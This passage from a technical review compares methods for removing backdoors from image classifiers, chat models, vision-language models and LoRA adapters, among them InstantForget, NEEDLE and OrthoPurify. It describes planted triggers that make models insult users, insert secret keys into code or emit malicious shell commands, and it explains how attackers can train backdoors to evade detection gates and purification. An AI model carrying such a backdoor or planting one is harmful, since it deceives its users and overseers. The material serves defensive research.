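| Clean dog | (0, 0, 10) | (5, −2.5, 7.5) |
| Triggered cat or dog | (10, 0, 0) | (5, 2.5, 2.5) |

The clean pictures now have the same average as the triggered ones, (5, 2.5, 2.5), as LEACE guarantees. The network still recognises clean cats and dogs, but it also still labels every triggered picture "aeroplane", because 5 is the highest of the three scores. A real aeroplane at (10, 0, 0) would also move to (5, 2.5, 2.5) and keep its correct label.

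Yu's plain projection would give the triggered picture and the real aeroplane three equal scores each, of about 3.3. Any small difference that tipped the triggered picture away from "aeroplane" would probably tip the real one away too.

LEACE raised target-class accuracy in Yu's tests from 96.9% to 99.6%, which is not necessarily an improvement. A network biased towards "aeroplane" will recognise more real aeroplanes but may also mislabel more images of other classes. In the example, the aeroplane score of a clean cat rises from 0 to 5. Yu writes that LEACE preserves utility almost perfectly, but reports only target-class accuracy when comparing these edits.

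The other method comes from work on making a network forget an entire class. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, call it DAMP. They compute a prototype for every class and remove from the unwanted class's prototype everything that a combination of the other prototypes can reproduce. They scale the remainder to length 1 to get a direction q, and change the next layer's weights to

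W(I − αqqᵀ).

The strength α depends on how accurately a simple classifier separates the unwanted class from the others. If its accuracy is a, the method starts with 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 95% gives 0.9 and random guessing gives zero. The method then reduces this value in the earlier layers, which tend to contain features that many classes share.

DAMP works well for its original purpose, removing whole classes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on the removed class from 75.6% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 84.8% to 86.2%. It was less selective in some harder tests. When it was used to remove 5% of the Tiny ImageNet classes from a small network, accuracy on the rest fell from 54.8% to 34.7%.

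Yu's version treats the triggered pictures as the unwanted class and keeps the prototypes of all the clean classes, including the target. It edits only the last layer. After the edit, the attack success rate was still 99.5% and target-class accuracy was still 96.9%.

Yu attributes this to the rule for choosing α, which suits a class the network is meant to forget. But α should be large if triggered activations are easy to tell from clean ones, as Yu's detection results suggest they usually are. The direction is probably a bigger problem. Suppose clean aeroplanes average (10, 0), triggered pictures average (10, 1) and the aeroplane weights are (1, 0). To protect the target class, the method removes the component along the aeroplane prototype, which is also the feature that the trigger exploits. The remaining direction, q = (0, 1), has no effect on the aeroplane score.

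A defender could also add an explicit rule to protect the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds such a rule to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, requires the edit to remove the directions that vary with the unwanted property and leave the directions that vary with the task unchanged. These requirements conflict when the directions nearly coincide. Suppose an edit must send the trigger direction (1, 0) to zero but preserve the target-class direction (0.96, 0.28). The only linear edit that does both sends (0, 1) to about (3.43, 1), which makes an unrelated feature more than three times as large and points it mostly along the trigger direction. If the two directions coincided exactly, no edit could satisfy both requirements.

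### Editing only suspicious inputs

Yu's own defence, InstantForget, checks each picture as it arrives and changes the activations only if they look unusual. It doesn't try to remove the trigger's direction, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

The defender first runs 2,000 clean pictures through the network and calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their activations just before the last layer. (The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Yu adds a small constant to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable.) Every new picture then gets a score called the squared Mahalanobis distance:

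s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

This score measures how far h is from the average, relative to how much clean pictures vary in that direction. For example, if two independent activations have variances of 100 and 1, a shift of 10 adds only 1 to the score in the first but 100 in the second. A trigger that moves h mainly towards the target class can therefore still stand out if it also causes a small shift in a direction in which clean pictures vary little.

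The defender sets a threshold τ that 10% of a separate set of clean pictures exceed. The edit is

h → (1 − β)h + βM_n if s(h) > τ,

and otherwise h stays the same. M_n is the average activation vector of clean pictures outside the target class, so the defender has to know or guess which class that is. In the main tests β is 1, so M_n completely replaces the suspicious activations.

| Edit | Average ASR | Target-class accuracy |
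|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Projection | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| LEACE | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| DAMP-style edit | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| InstantForget | 7.1% | 84.7% |

With InstantForget, the attack success rate was below 1% for BadNets, Blended and SIG, but 27.7% for WaNet. The gate flagged only 72.2% of the WaNet pictures, and the model still gave the attacker's answer for nearly all the rest.

Both the gate and the replacement vector are necessary. Flagging pictures without editing them leaves the ASR unchanged, and replacing the flagged activations with the target class's average leaves it at 99.8%. Replacing every picture's activations with M_n reduces the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy falls to 9.8% and target-class accuracy to zero, because the network predicts the same class for every picture.

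The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever InstantForget flags a picture. With β = 1, all flagged pictures have identical activations, so they receive the same label whatever they show. The network no longer labels a triggered picture of a cat "aeroplane", but it labels it correctly only if the shared label happens to be "cat". The method is closer to a detector that rejects suspicious inputs than to a repair, and a system that openly declined to classify them might be more useful.

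Yu also compared InstantForget with four methods that change the weights: Fine-Pruning, I-BAU, NAD and NPD. Their average ASRs were between 33% and 57%, compared with 7.1% for InstantForget. However, they kept clean accuracy between 92.5% and 94.2%, compared with 89.2% for InstantForget. Yu had planned to include eight more methods but could not get complete results for them. One was FT-SAM, which almost eliminated WaNet in the PGBD tests. A network retrained from scratch on clean data had an ASR of 2.0% and a clean accuracy of 95.3%.

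### The cost to ordinary pictures

The threshold flags about a tenth of clean pictures by design, and almost all of them then get a wrong label. This lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%. Yu gives a mathematical bound on such false alarms. If the defender sets the threshold with n clean pictures and future clean pictures come from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − d the false-alarm rate is no more than

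0.10 + √(ln(2/d) / 2n).

For n = 2,000 and d = 0.05, the bound is about 13%. But it applies to clean pictures as a whole, and the gate may flag some classes more often than others. The bound also doesn't cover how many triggered pictures the gate will catch.

Accuracy on the target class fell by 12.2 points, about twice the overall drop, because the replacement vector is chosen to avoid that class. When the gate flags a real aeroplane, the network therefore misclassifies it.

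Target-class accuracy was 93.7% when the target was changed from aeroplanes to cars, but 72.6% when it was changed to cats. Cats are hard for these networks to classify anyway, and Yu doesn't give their accuracy before the edit, so the gate may not be responsible for the whole difference. The ASR was similar for all three targets, between 5% and 8%.

On brain scans and chest X-rays, InstantForget eliminated both attacks Yu tried, and target-class accuracy was between 74% and 80% afterwards. For a medical classifier, misclassifying a quarter of the cases in one class could matter more than the backdoor. The method did worse on ModelNet10, a collection of three-dimensional shapes. It stopped an attack that added a small patch of points, but target-class accuracy was 56% afterwards. When the trigger was a faint change to the whole shape, the gate flagged only 17% of triggered inputs, and the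 ASR was 51.4%.

### Where the gate fails

Yu applied the same settings to eight network designs. The average ASR was below 11% in six of them, including three where it was below 1%, but it was 89.1% in VGG16-BN and 72.0% in EfficientNet-B0. In VGG16-BN, the gate flagged about 10% of triggered pictures, the same rate as for clean ones, so it was no better than chance.

The two failures may come from how the distance behaves in different networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied a related problem, detecting pictures unlike a network's training data. They found that the quality of Mahalanobis detectors varied greatly between models, and traced this to differences in the lengths of the activation vectors. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 models. Yu did not try this, so it is only a possible remedy for the two failures.

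The amount of poisoning may also matter. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that triggered and clean activations were clearly separate when 10% of the training data was poisoned but overlapped at 1%. Yu's main tests all used 10%, so they may overstate the gate's reliability against an attacker who poisons less of the data.

An attacker who anticipates the defence can defeat it. Yu trained backdoored networks with an extra penalty that kept triggered activations close to the centre of the clean ones. The gate still flagged 96.9% of triggered pictures, but the ASR after the edit was 99.6%. If β was again 1, the edit gave every flagged picture the activations M_n, so the network must have been classifying M_n itself as the target.

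A defender could discover this without any triggered pictures by passing M_n through the last layer and reading the label. Yu recommends a similar check before deployment, which measures how far the target's score is below the highest score after the reset. If M_n gives the target label, the defender could try another replacement, such as the average of a single class other than the target. Yu did not test this, and an attacker might also be able to plan for it.

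## Loss of refusals, and edits that protect chosen features

Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Removing a backdoor can weaken this behaviour even when the backdoor is unrelated to refusal. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson studied a backdoor that makes Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight chat model from Google, reply "You are stupid!". The model gave harmful answers to 47.5% of a set of harmful requests before they removed the backdoor's direction from its weights, and to about 61.5% afterwards.

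*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, similarly interfered with refusal. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction only partly restored the model's safety.

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor's direction but tries to hold the model's refusal directions fixed.

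### Estimating the directions

The defender must already know the trigger and where it goes in the prompt. They take 100 ordinary prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each, and record the model's activations at every layer while it writes responses to both sets. For each layer, μ_t is the average activation with the trigger and μ_o is the average without it, so the difference μ_t − μ_o shows how the trigger moves the activations. The defender removes the part of this difference that lies along μ_o and scales the rest to length 1 to get the layer's backdoor direction b.

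The averages cover the whole response. When Kim and colleagues computed a direction from whole responses and removed it from Gemma, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5.5%. It stayed at 100% when they used only the last piece of the prompt.

For refusals, the defender collects 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts. In each pair, the model refused one prompt and complied with another from the same category of harm. The average difference between refusing and complying, adjusted and scaled in much the same way as b, is the main refusal direction r. To capture variation between pairs that r misses, the defender subtracts the average difference from each pair's own difference, removes the part along r, and uses SVD to find the three directions in which the remainder varies most. These three directions and r are perpendicular to one another. They form the columns of a matrix R and span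 the "refusal subspace".

To check that these directions affect refusals, Kim and colleagues removed them from the activations at one middle layer of Gemma. They tested harmful requests that the model normally refused, and the unmodified model refused 95.3% of them. Removing r lowered this to 48.4%, removing the other three directions lowered it to 26.6%, and removing all four lowered it to 18.0%. Equally large changes along random directions lowered it to between 56% and 81%, so part of the drop comes from disturbing the model at all. The rest of the drop suggests that a defender who protected only r would miss much of what supports refusal.

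The next table shows how much of b lies in the refusal subspace. Each value is the length of b's projection, ‖Rᵀb‖, which is 0 if b is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if b lies entirely inside it.

| Backdoor | Gemma: r only | Gemma: all four | Qwen: r only | Qwen: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Puts a secret key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
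| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

These models' activations have about 2,500 dimensions, and a random direction in that space would typically score around 0.04 against four directions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated behaviours could overlap more than that by chance. The large values for the third backdoor are unsurprising because its output is a refusal. The overlap for insults is harder to explain, though responding with an insult is also a way of not answering.

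### Removing one projection and keeping another

Let W be a matrix that writes a layer's output into the model's running representation of the text. The defender wants a new matrix that satisfies two conditions:

bᵀW(new) = 0 and RᵀW(new) = RᵀW.

The first condition stops the matrix from writing anything along the backdoor direction b, and the second preserves what it writes along the four refusal directions. Plain projection, (I − bbᵀ)W, meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if b is perpendicular to all four refusal directions.

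NEEDLE first finds the part of b outside the refusal subspace,

u = (I − RRᵀ)b,

and then sets

W(new) = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Since u is perpendicular to every column of R, subtracting multiples of u cannot change the refusal projections. The dot product of b and u is ‖u‖², so the subtraction lowers the backdoor projection by bᵀW, to zero.

The projection example at the start of the report used the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an ordinary input with activations (5, 0). Suppose that b = (0.6, 0.8) and that the first coordinate measures refusal, so r = (1, 0). Plain projection reduced the refusal value from 5 to 3.2. For NEEDLE, u = (0, 0.8), ‖u‖² = 0.64 and b·h = 3, so the result is

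(5, 0) − (3 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (5, −3.75).

The edit keeps the refusal value at 5 and makes the projection on b equal to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0. To do this, it moves the second coordinate by 3.75, compared with 2.4 under plain projection.

NEEDLE's change is 1/‖u‖ times as large as plain projection's. For an overlap of 0.40 it is only 9% larger, but for 0.86 it is nearly twice as large. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the formula would not work. Because the change grows with the overlap, the same method would not rescue the aeroplane class in the previous section, where the trigger direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the target's weights. Protecting the aeroplane direction would keep that example's score at 10 but push the other coordinate from 0 to about −34.

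The exact form of the edit matters. Fu and Gao tested a version of NEEDLE that left an ASR of 58.3%, but their version protects a direction of ordinary activity instead of the refusal subspace. It also projects out u itself, which leaves the protected part of the backdoor direction in place. In the example above, a trigger that adds (3, 4) to the activations would still add (3, 0) after their edit, with a projection of 1.8 on b.

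### Correcting the drift between layers

Keeping RᵀW fixed does not fully protect refusals, because edits to lower layers change W's input. NEEDLE therefore works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34 and checks the refusal projections at each step.

After editing a layer, the defender runs the partly edited model on responses that the original backdoored model wrote. At several points in each response they compute

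d = Rᵀ(h − h′),

where h is the original model's activation vector and h′ is the edited model's. The four numbers in d show how far the refusal projections have drifted. The defender then fits a linear rule C that predicts d from z, the internal activations of the layer's MLP block. There are many more of these activations than examples, so the fit also penalises large coefficients.

Finally, the defender adds VC to the matrix that produces the MLP block's output, where

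V = R − u(bᵀR) / ‖u‖².

V plays the same role as u did in the first edit. The correction adds the predicted amounts to the refusal projections because RᵀV = I, and it adds nothing along the backdoor direction because bᵀV = 0. The procedure uses no gradient training.

### How much the protection helps

Kim and colleagues compared several versions of the edit on the insult backdoor in Gemma. The third column shows the rise in the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

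| Version | ASR | Rise in harmful responses | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove b, protect nothing | 5.5% | 14.01 points | 0.26% |
| Protect r only | 2.0% | 11.62 points | 0.67% |
| Protect all four, one-step edit | 3.0% | 7.10 points | 0.02% |
| Protect all four, edit and correct layer by layer | 3.0% | 5.83 points | 0.21% |

The safety test has 749 prompts, so protecting the whole subspace and correcting it prevented harmful answers to about 60 of them, which is a substantial effect. The value of the correction is much less certain, because the difference between 7.10 and 5.83 points is about ten prompts. A version that protected all four directions without the correction had a rise of 6.70 points.

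Results for Qwen3-4B support the main finding. Removing the insult backdoor raised harmful responses by 12.77 points without protection and by 3.96 with NEEDLE.

Even the full method made Gemma less safe, perhaps because four directions do not capture everything that supports refusal. Editing the early layers too preserved refusals best, limiting the loss of safety to about two points, but it caused the larger loss of general capability described earlier.

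### Comparison with retraining

The main tests used six backdoors in each model, each pairing one of the three behaviours in the overlap table with one of two triggers. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that involve fine-tuning. Two of them, plain fine-tuning and CROW, also appeared in the ProtoPurify tests. A third, OSFT, fine-tunes the model on ordinary answers to prompts that contain the trigger, so the defender needs the same knowledge as for NEEDLE. In the fourth, BD-VAX, the defender trains clean and backdoored copies and looks for the components that differ, as in ProtoPurify, but then fine-tunes the model.

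The table gives averages over the six backdoors, with Gemma's result first and Qwen's second. Capability is the average score on five general tests, including mathematics and instruction following. KL divergence measures how much the repair changed the model's next-word probabilities on clean prompts, and is zero if they did not change.

| Repair | ASR | Change in capability | Change in harmful responses (points) | KL divergence |
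|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.3% / 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.4% / 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

NEEDLE is the only method here with a low average ASR on both models. OSFT almost eliminated the insult and refusal backdoors, but the code backdoor still worked at least 84% of the time. NEEDLE has its clearest advantage on the code backdoor, where it lowered the ASR to zero in all four tests. On Qwen, the best of the other methods left that backdoor working 74% of the time with one trigger and 33% with the other.

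The low KL divergence shows only that the repaired model stays close to the backdoored one. Some of these backdoored models had lost general ability when Kim and colleagues planted the backdoor, and a repair that restores this ability raises the KL divergence. With the year trigger and the insult backdoor, plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples removed the attack from Gemma completely, raised its capability score from 61.8 to 63.1 and lowered harmful responses from 64.3% to 42.1%. NEEDLE left an ASR of 0.5%, lowered the score to 61.0 and raised harmful responses to 67.3%. A defender would prefer fine-tuning in that case, although it hardly affected the backdoors that produce refusals or insert keys.

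Qwen's apparent improvement in average harmful responses comes entirely from one backdoor. Harmful responses fell by 28.5 points after that backdoor was removed, but rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other backdoors.

NEEDLE's largest increase in harmful responses, from 6.8% to 15.9%, was on Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger and the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. This backdoor was also the hardest to remove from Qwen, where the ASR was 11.5% with one trigger and 15.5% with the other. OSFT lowered it to 0.5%, but harmful responses then rose to around 20%. When the attacker's output is a refusal, the defender has to distinguish it from the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests, which the model represents in nearly the same way.

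NEEDLE also worked on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, where the ASR for the insult backdoor fell from 100% to 0.5% and the rate of harmful responses did not change. It removed the same backdoor from two models in which the attacker had changed all the weights, but the rate of harmful responses rose by 1.3 points in one and 2.5 points in the other.

### Features that nobody chose to protect

NEEDLE can only repair a backdoor whose trigger the defender has found. Kim and colleagues present it as a step to run after a tool that recovers triggers, and any mistake by that tool carries over into the estimate of b. They tested only backdoors with simple, explicit triggers, and none were designed to evade the method. They also did not test whether later fine-tuning restores a removed backdoor, which the next section discusses.

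The protection covers refusals because Kim and colleagues knew to look for them. Other features that overlap b could still be damaged. When they translated the removed directions into words, the direction for the code backdoor gave "KEY", "TOKEN", "SECRET" and "ApiKey", and the one for insults gave "stupid", "ignorant" and "incompetent". These words show that the method found the attack, but a model also needs such concepts to review code that handles passwords or to recognise an abusive message. The five general tests and two coding tests might not detect that damage.

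One response is to search for features that need protection. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, do this for a different problem, stopping an image generator from producing nudity or violence. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. They first identify the features that respond most to the unwanted content and subtract them from the activations. They then run the autoencoder again and see which harmless features have changed most. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions spanning those harmless features, and d is the unwanted direction, the method subtracts only

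d* = (I − QQᵀ)d.

On a set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found 5 exposed body parts, down from 646. A score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts hardly changed, going from 31.34 to 31.33.

A defender could use the same search against backdoors, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. The edit leaves in place any part of the unwanted direction that is shared with the protected features, and for a backdoor that part might be enough to produce the attacker's output. Yu's gated reset edits only the inputs that look suspicious, so it doesn't require choosing features to protect, but it has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

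### Protecting whatever clean training uses

OrthoPurify, a method from Yang and colleagues, protects ordinary features without specifying which ones. It repairs vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. In these models, an adapter translates an image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Customers often fine-tune only the adapter, so an attacker can plant the backdoor there. The defender needs the original public adapter, the suspect one and 64 clean examples, but does not need to know the trigger.

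ProtoPurify shrinks the parts of an update that resemble known backdoors, whereas OrthoPurify removes the parts that do not resemble clean fine-tuning. OrthoPurify relies on the pattern described earlier, in which most of the main directions in a backdoored update nearly coincide with those of clean fine-tuning, but a few, which Yang and colleagues call "hijacked", are almost perpendicular to them.

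The pattern first appeared in a comparison of the suspect adapter with a fully trained clean one, which a defender does not have. OrthoPurify replaces the clean adapter with a rough copy, made by fine-tuning the public adapter for eight steps on the clean examples. This copy has barely learned the task, but its weights have already moved in the right directions. After only two steps, the hijacked directions found with it had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using the full clean adapter.

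For each weight matrix, the defender subtracts the public weights from the suspect ones to get ΔW, and uses SVD to find the k = 10 input directions to which the update responds most strongly. They do the same for the rough clean copy. They then match the two sets by principal angles. The first angle is the smallest one between any direction in one ten-dimensional space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A small angle means that both updates use nearly the same direction. If the angle is above 50°, the defender treats the suspect update's direction as hijacked and makes it a column of D. The repaired matrix is

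W(new) = W − ΔW DDᵀ.

For example, suppose k = 2 and the suspect update responds to (1, 0, 0) with strength 4 and to (0, 0, 1) with strength 3. The clean copy's two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.94, 0.34). The first pair coincide, so their angle is 0°. The second pair have a cosine of 0.34 and an angle of 70°, so the defender removes the response to (0, 0, 1) and keeps the response to (1, 0, 0). This stops a trigger that uses the third coordinate, but it would also remove a legitimate skill that uses it if the clean examples did not require that skill.

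The value of k determines how much of the update the defender inspects. With k = 3, several attacks kept a high ASR, presumably because some of their directions were not among the three strongest. The 50° threshold matters less because it falls in the wide gap between the shared and hijacked directions. Any threshold from 30° to 70° stopped the four attacks used in that test.

### OrthoPurify's results

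Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with 512 pictures for each combination. In all 24 tests, the ASR was between 82% and 100% before the repair and 0% afterwards. The table shows performance on clean pictures before and after the repair. The caption scores use CIDEr, which can exceed 100, and the question scores come from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each picture, and TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

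| Attack | LLaVA: captions | Qwen: captions | LLaVA: questions | Qwen: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 121.5 → 125.9 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 84.2 → 80.0 |
| Blended | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 83.6 → 86.0 |
| WaNet | 121.5 → 126.2 | 68.0 → 69.8 | 76.1 → 79.7 | 84.9 → 84.6 |
| ISSBA | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.0 → 64.9 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 83.1 → 84.8 |
| TrojVLM | 107.7 → 130.1 | 79.2 → 74.1 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 83.7 → 81.3 |
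| VLOOD | 117.4 → 121.8 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

OrthoPurify has more consistent ASRs than any other removal method in this report, and it takes under a minute on one graphics card. Clean fine-tuning with 1,000 examples took 25 minutes on two cards, and the BadNets backdoor in LLaVA's captions still worked 98% of the time. OrthoPurify also eliminated the two attacks that Yang and colleagues planted by fine-tuning all of LLaVA. When the backdoor was only in the image encoder, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%.

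Clean performance fell in nine of the 24 tests, mostly by small amounts, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell 8.8 points after the VLOOD repair. Yang and colleagues tested each model only on the task it had been fine-tuned for, so they did not check whether a repaired captioning model could still answer questions or whether it still refused harmful requests.

They also ran OrthoPurify on models without a backdoor. It found directions to remove in every one:

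| Clean model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 125.23 | 133.07 |
| Qwen, captions | 67.61 | 70.07 |
| LLaVA, questions | 71.03 | 66.93 |
| Qwen, questions | 84.24 | 85.87 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a defender can safely apply the method to any model as a precaution. Three of the four results support this, but a loss of 4.1 points on a clean model is not negligible. If this test also used 512 pictures, chance could explain part of the loss and some of the gains. The gains suggest that some removed directions had little use, perhaps because they reflected quirks of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples.

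The choice of clean examples also affects caption quality. For BadNets on LLaVA, the caption score rose from 121.5 to 125.9 when the 64 examples came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data. It fell to 111.8 when the examples came from a different collection of photographs, and to 112.0 when they had much shorter captions. The ASR was zero each time, so a defender who measured only ASR would miss the difference. With unsuitable examples, the rough clean copy moves in slightly different directions, and OrthoPurify wrongly treats part of the customer's task as a backdoor.

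An attacker can also make the backdoor resemble ordinary learning. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the clean copy's ten directions and penalises any change outside them during training. With moderate penalties, the ASR was still 91% to 96% after the standard repair. A stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor without any repair. Against the moderate penalties, lowering the threshold from 50° to 20° brought the ASR to zero, but it also caught directions that ordinary fine-tuning uses, and in three of the five cases the caption score fell by six to nine points. Yang and colleagues advise defenders to choose the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance, because without the trigger they cannot tell whether 50° has worked.

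## Projection on LoRA adapters: harm to clean ones and the return of backdoors

OrthoPurify compares a suspect adapter with clean fine-tuning before removing anything. An edit that needs less compute skips the comparison and removes the direction in which the adapter reacts most to a change in the prompt. Fu and Gao tested this edit on LoRA adapters, which users download from public sites and attach to a base model they trust. It stopped most of the backdoors in about five seconds. But it also undid most of what a harmless adapter had learned, and a little further training brought the backdoors back.

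### Finding the direction

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by βBA, where β is a fixed scale. In these tests, A compresses the layer's input to eight numbers, and B expands the eight numbers into the layer's output. The defender takes 12 ordinary instructions and six short phrases, adds each phrase to the end of each instruction, and calculates

δ = BA(z_t − z),

where z is the average activation entering the layer without the phrase and z_t is the average with it. This gives 72 vectors for each matrix. The defender subtracts their average, uses SVD to find the direction u in which they vary most, and replaces B with

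(I − uuᵀ)B.

A and the base model stay the same. Each matrix needs its own direction, because a shared direction lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 60.4% to 24.2%.

In the main test, the backdoor made a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answer with a malicious shell command. Fu and Gao tested 50 instructions that they had not used to find the direction, each with 20 different endings, most of them variants of the trigger. The ASR fell from 70.3% to zero. It also fell to zero in five other tests, with models of up to seven billion parameters. However, those tests apparently reused the 12 instructions from the calibration.

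### Why "thank you" works as well as the trigger

The defender does not need to know the trigger. Fu and Gao made an adapter with three triggers, each producing a different malicious output, and calibrated the projection with polite endings such as "please" and "thank you". The attack success rate fell from 61.8% to zero, as it did when they calibrated with the triggers themselves.

This works because B amplifies some inputs more than others. Suppose SVD splits B into two parts, with strengths 3 and 2, and the phrases make A's output vary with variance 1 along both of B's input directions. B's output then has variance 9 along the first output direction and 4 along the second, so the defender's SVD picks the first. A phrase would lead to the second direction only if the standard deviation of A's output were more than 1.5 times as large along the second input direction as along the first. In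 the real adapter, the second part was typically about two thirds as strong as the first, as in this example.

A single polite phrase typically moved the output at an angle of about 54° to B's strongest direction, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.59. Pooling all 72 differences raised the typical similarity to 0.92. Calibrating with the real trigger gave 0.88.

This calculation finds the adapter's dominant direction but doesn't identify whether that direction belongs to a backdoor. In a clean adapter, it encodes the task. Even in the poisoned adapter, the direction overlapped heavily with ordinary activity. Its squared cosine with the main direction of the adapter's clean output averaged 0.55, compared with an average of 0.125 for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space.

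A defender could skip the phrases and remove B's strongest direction outright. This also lowered the ASR to zero, but it shortened B by 35.6%, compared with 19.0% for the calibrated projection. Perplexity on ordinary answers was also higher, at 31.2 instead of 23.3, so using the phrases does limit the damage.

The projection shortened B by 19.0%, but this understates the size of the edit because the part removed was 59% as long as B. Similarly, removing the 3 from the vector (3, 4) shortens it by only 20%, from 5 to 4, although the removed part is 60% as long as the original vector.

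The projection is less effective when the backdoor is spread over several directions. When the trigger was a sentence style built on double negatives, the ASR was still 54.2% after projection. On another model, Spark-X2.6-4B, the original trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao had to scale all of B down to 30% of its strength before that trigger stopped working.

Editing the wrong layers can make the backdoor worse. In some versions that edited only the early or middle layers, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 60.4% to as much as 70.8%. The share of trigger-free prompts that received the malicious command rose from 8.3% to 66.7%. Editing only the last third of the layers at full strength stopped the attack.

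### A harmless adapter loses its style

Fu and Gao also applied the projection to an adapter with no backdoor, which they had trained to answer technical questions with short commands. They used the polite phrases, as a defender who knew of no trigger would.

| Measure | Base model | Clean adapter | Clean adapter after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (characters) | 140.8 | 56.0 | 119.2 |
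| Perplexity on long reference replies | 43.7 | 75.5 | 40.7 |

The adapter had shortened the average reply by about 85 characters, and the projection reversed about three quarters of that change (about 63 characters). The projection reduced the norm of B by 23.2%, more than it did in the poisoned adapter.

A defender who did not know what the adapter was for would misread the perplexity figures. The reference replies are long and general, so an adapter trained to be brief predicts them badly. Perplexity fell by almost half after the projection because the adapter lost the style the user wanted, though the drop looks like an improvement. ProtoPurify lowered the accuracy of clean classifiers by about two points, but an accuracy test might not have detected a loss of style like this one.

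The experiment tested one adapter on one small model. Fu and Gao do not report whether the longer replies were still correct, so the damage may be limited to style. But the explanation for the damage applies to any adapter with a clearly dominant direction.

### Formats tied to the trigger

The harm also depends on how closely the adapter's task is connected to the backdoor. Fu and Gao trained another adapter to begin every answer with the heading "[Technical Solution]". The trigger made it replace that heading with one for a malicious command, so the direction that activated the backdoor also suppressed the usual heading. Format compliance in the next table is the share of 50 new prompts that received the correct heading.

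| Repair | ASR | Format compliance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 100% | 8.2 |
| Projection | 0.0% | 86% | 12.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.0% | 94% | 12.1 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.6% | 98% | 10.5 |
| Switching the adapter off | 0.0% | 0% | 24.6 |

Fine-Pruning here removes the least active of the adapter's eight internal channels, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes those that respond most to the trigger. Both kept the heading more often than projection did, but the difference between 86% and 94% is only four prompts. Fu and Gao also chose the number of channels to remove after looking at results on triggered prompts, which a real defender could not do.

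On a standard poisoned adapter, a different format test gave the opposite result. The share of answers with the required three-part structure rose from 50.0% to 91.7% after projection, compared with 83.3% for the base model. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so the test probably used 12 prompts, which would mean the repaired adapter beat the base model by one answer.

Projection had little measurable effect on general reasoning. Fu and Gao used 300 multiple-choice questions, divided equally between arithmetic, logic and code. The repaired model answered 38.3% correctly, compared with 38.7% for the base model and 41.3% for the poisoned model before repair. The logic score fell from 41% before the repair to 32% after it, though chance could account for much of that drop because there were only 100 logic questions. The comparison with the base model shows that the repaired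 adapter did no harm overall, but a user who downloaded the adapter also wants to know how much performance it lost in the repair.

Measured by perplexity on ordinary answers, little of the standard adapter's training was left after the repair. Its perplexity was 23.3, hardly better than the base model's 24.6 with no adapter. The adapter with the special heading kept more of its training, so how much survives varies from one adapter to another.

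### Screening before projecting

Fu and Gao conclude that a defender should test an adapter's behaviour for signs of a backdoor before projecting it, and should never project every uploaded adapter automatically. Yang and colleagues were less cautious about OrthoPurify, but their method can use a clean comparison.

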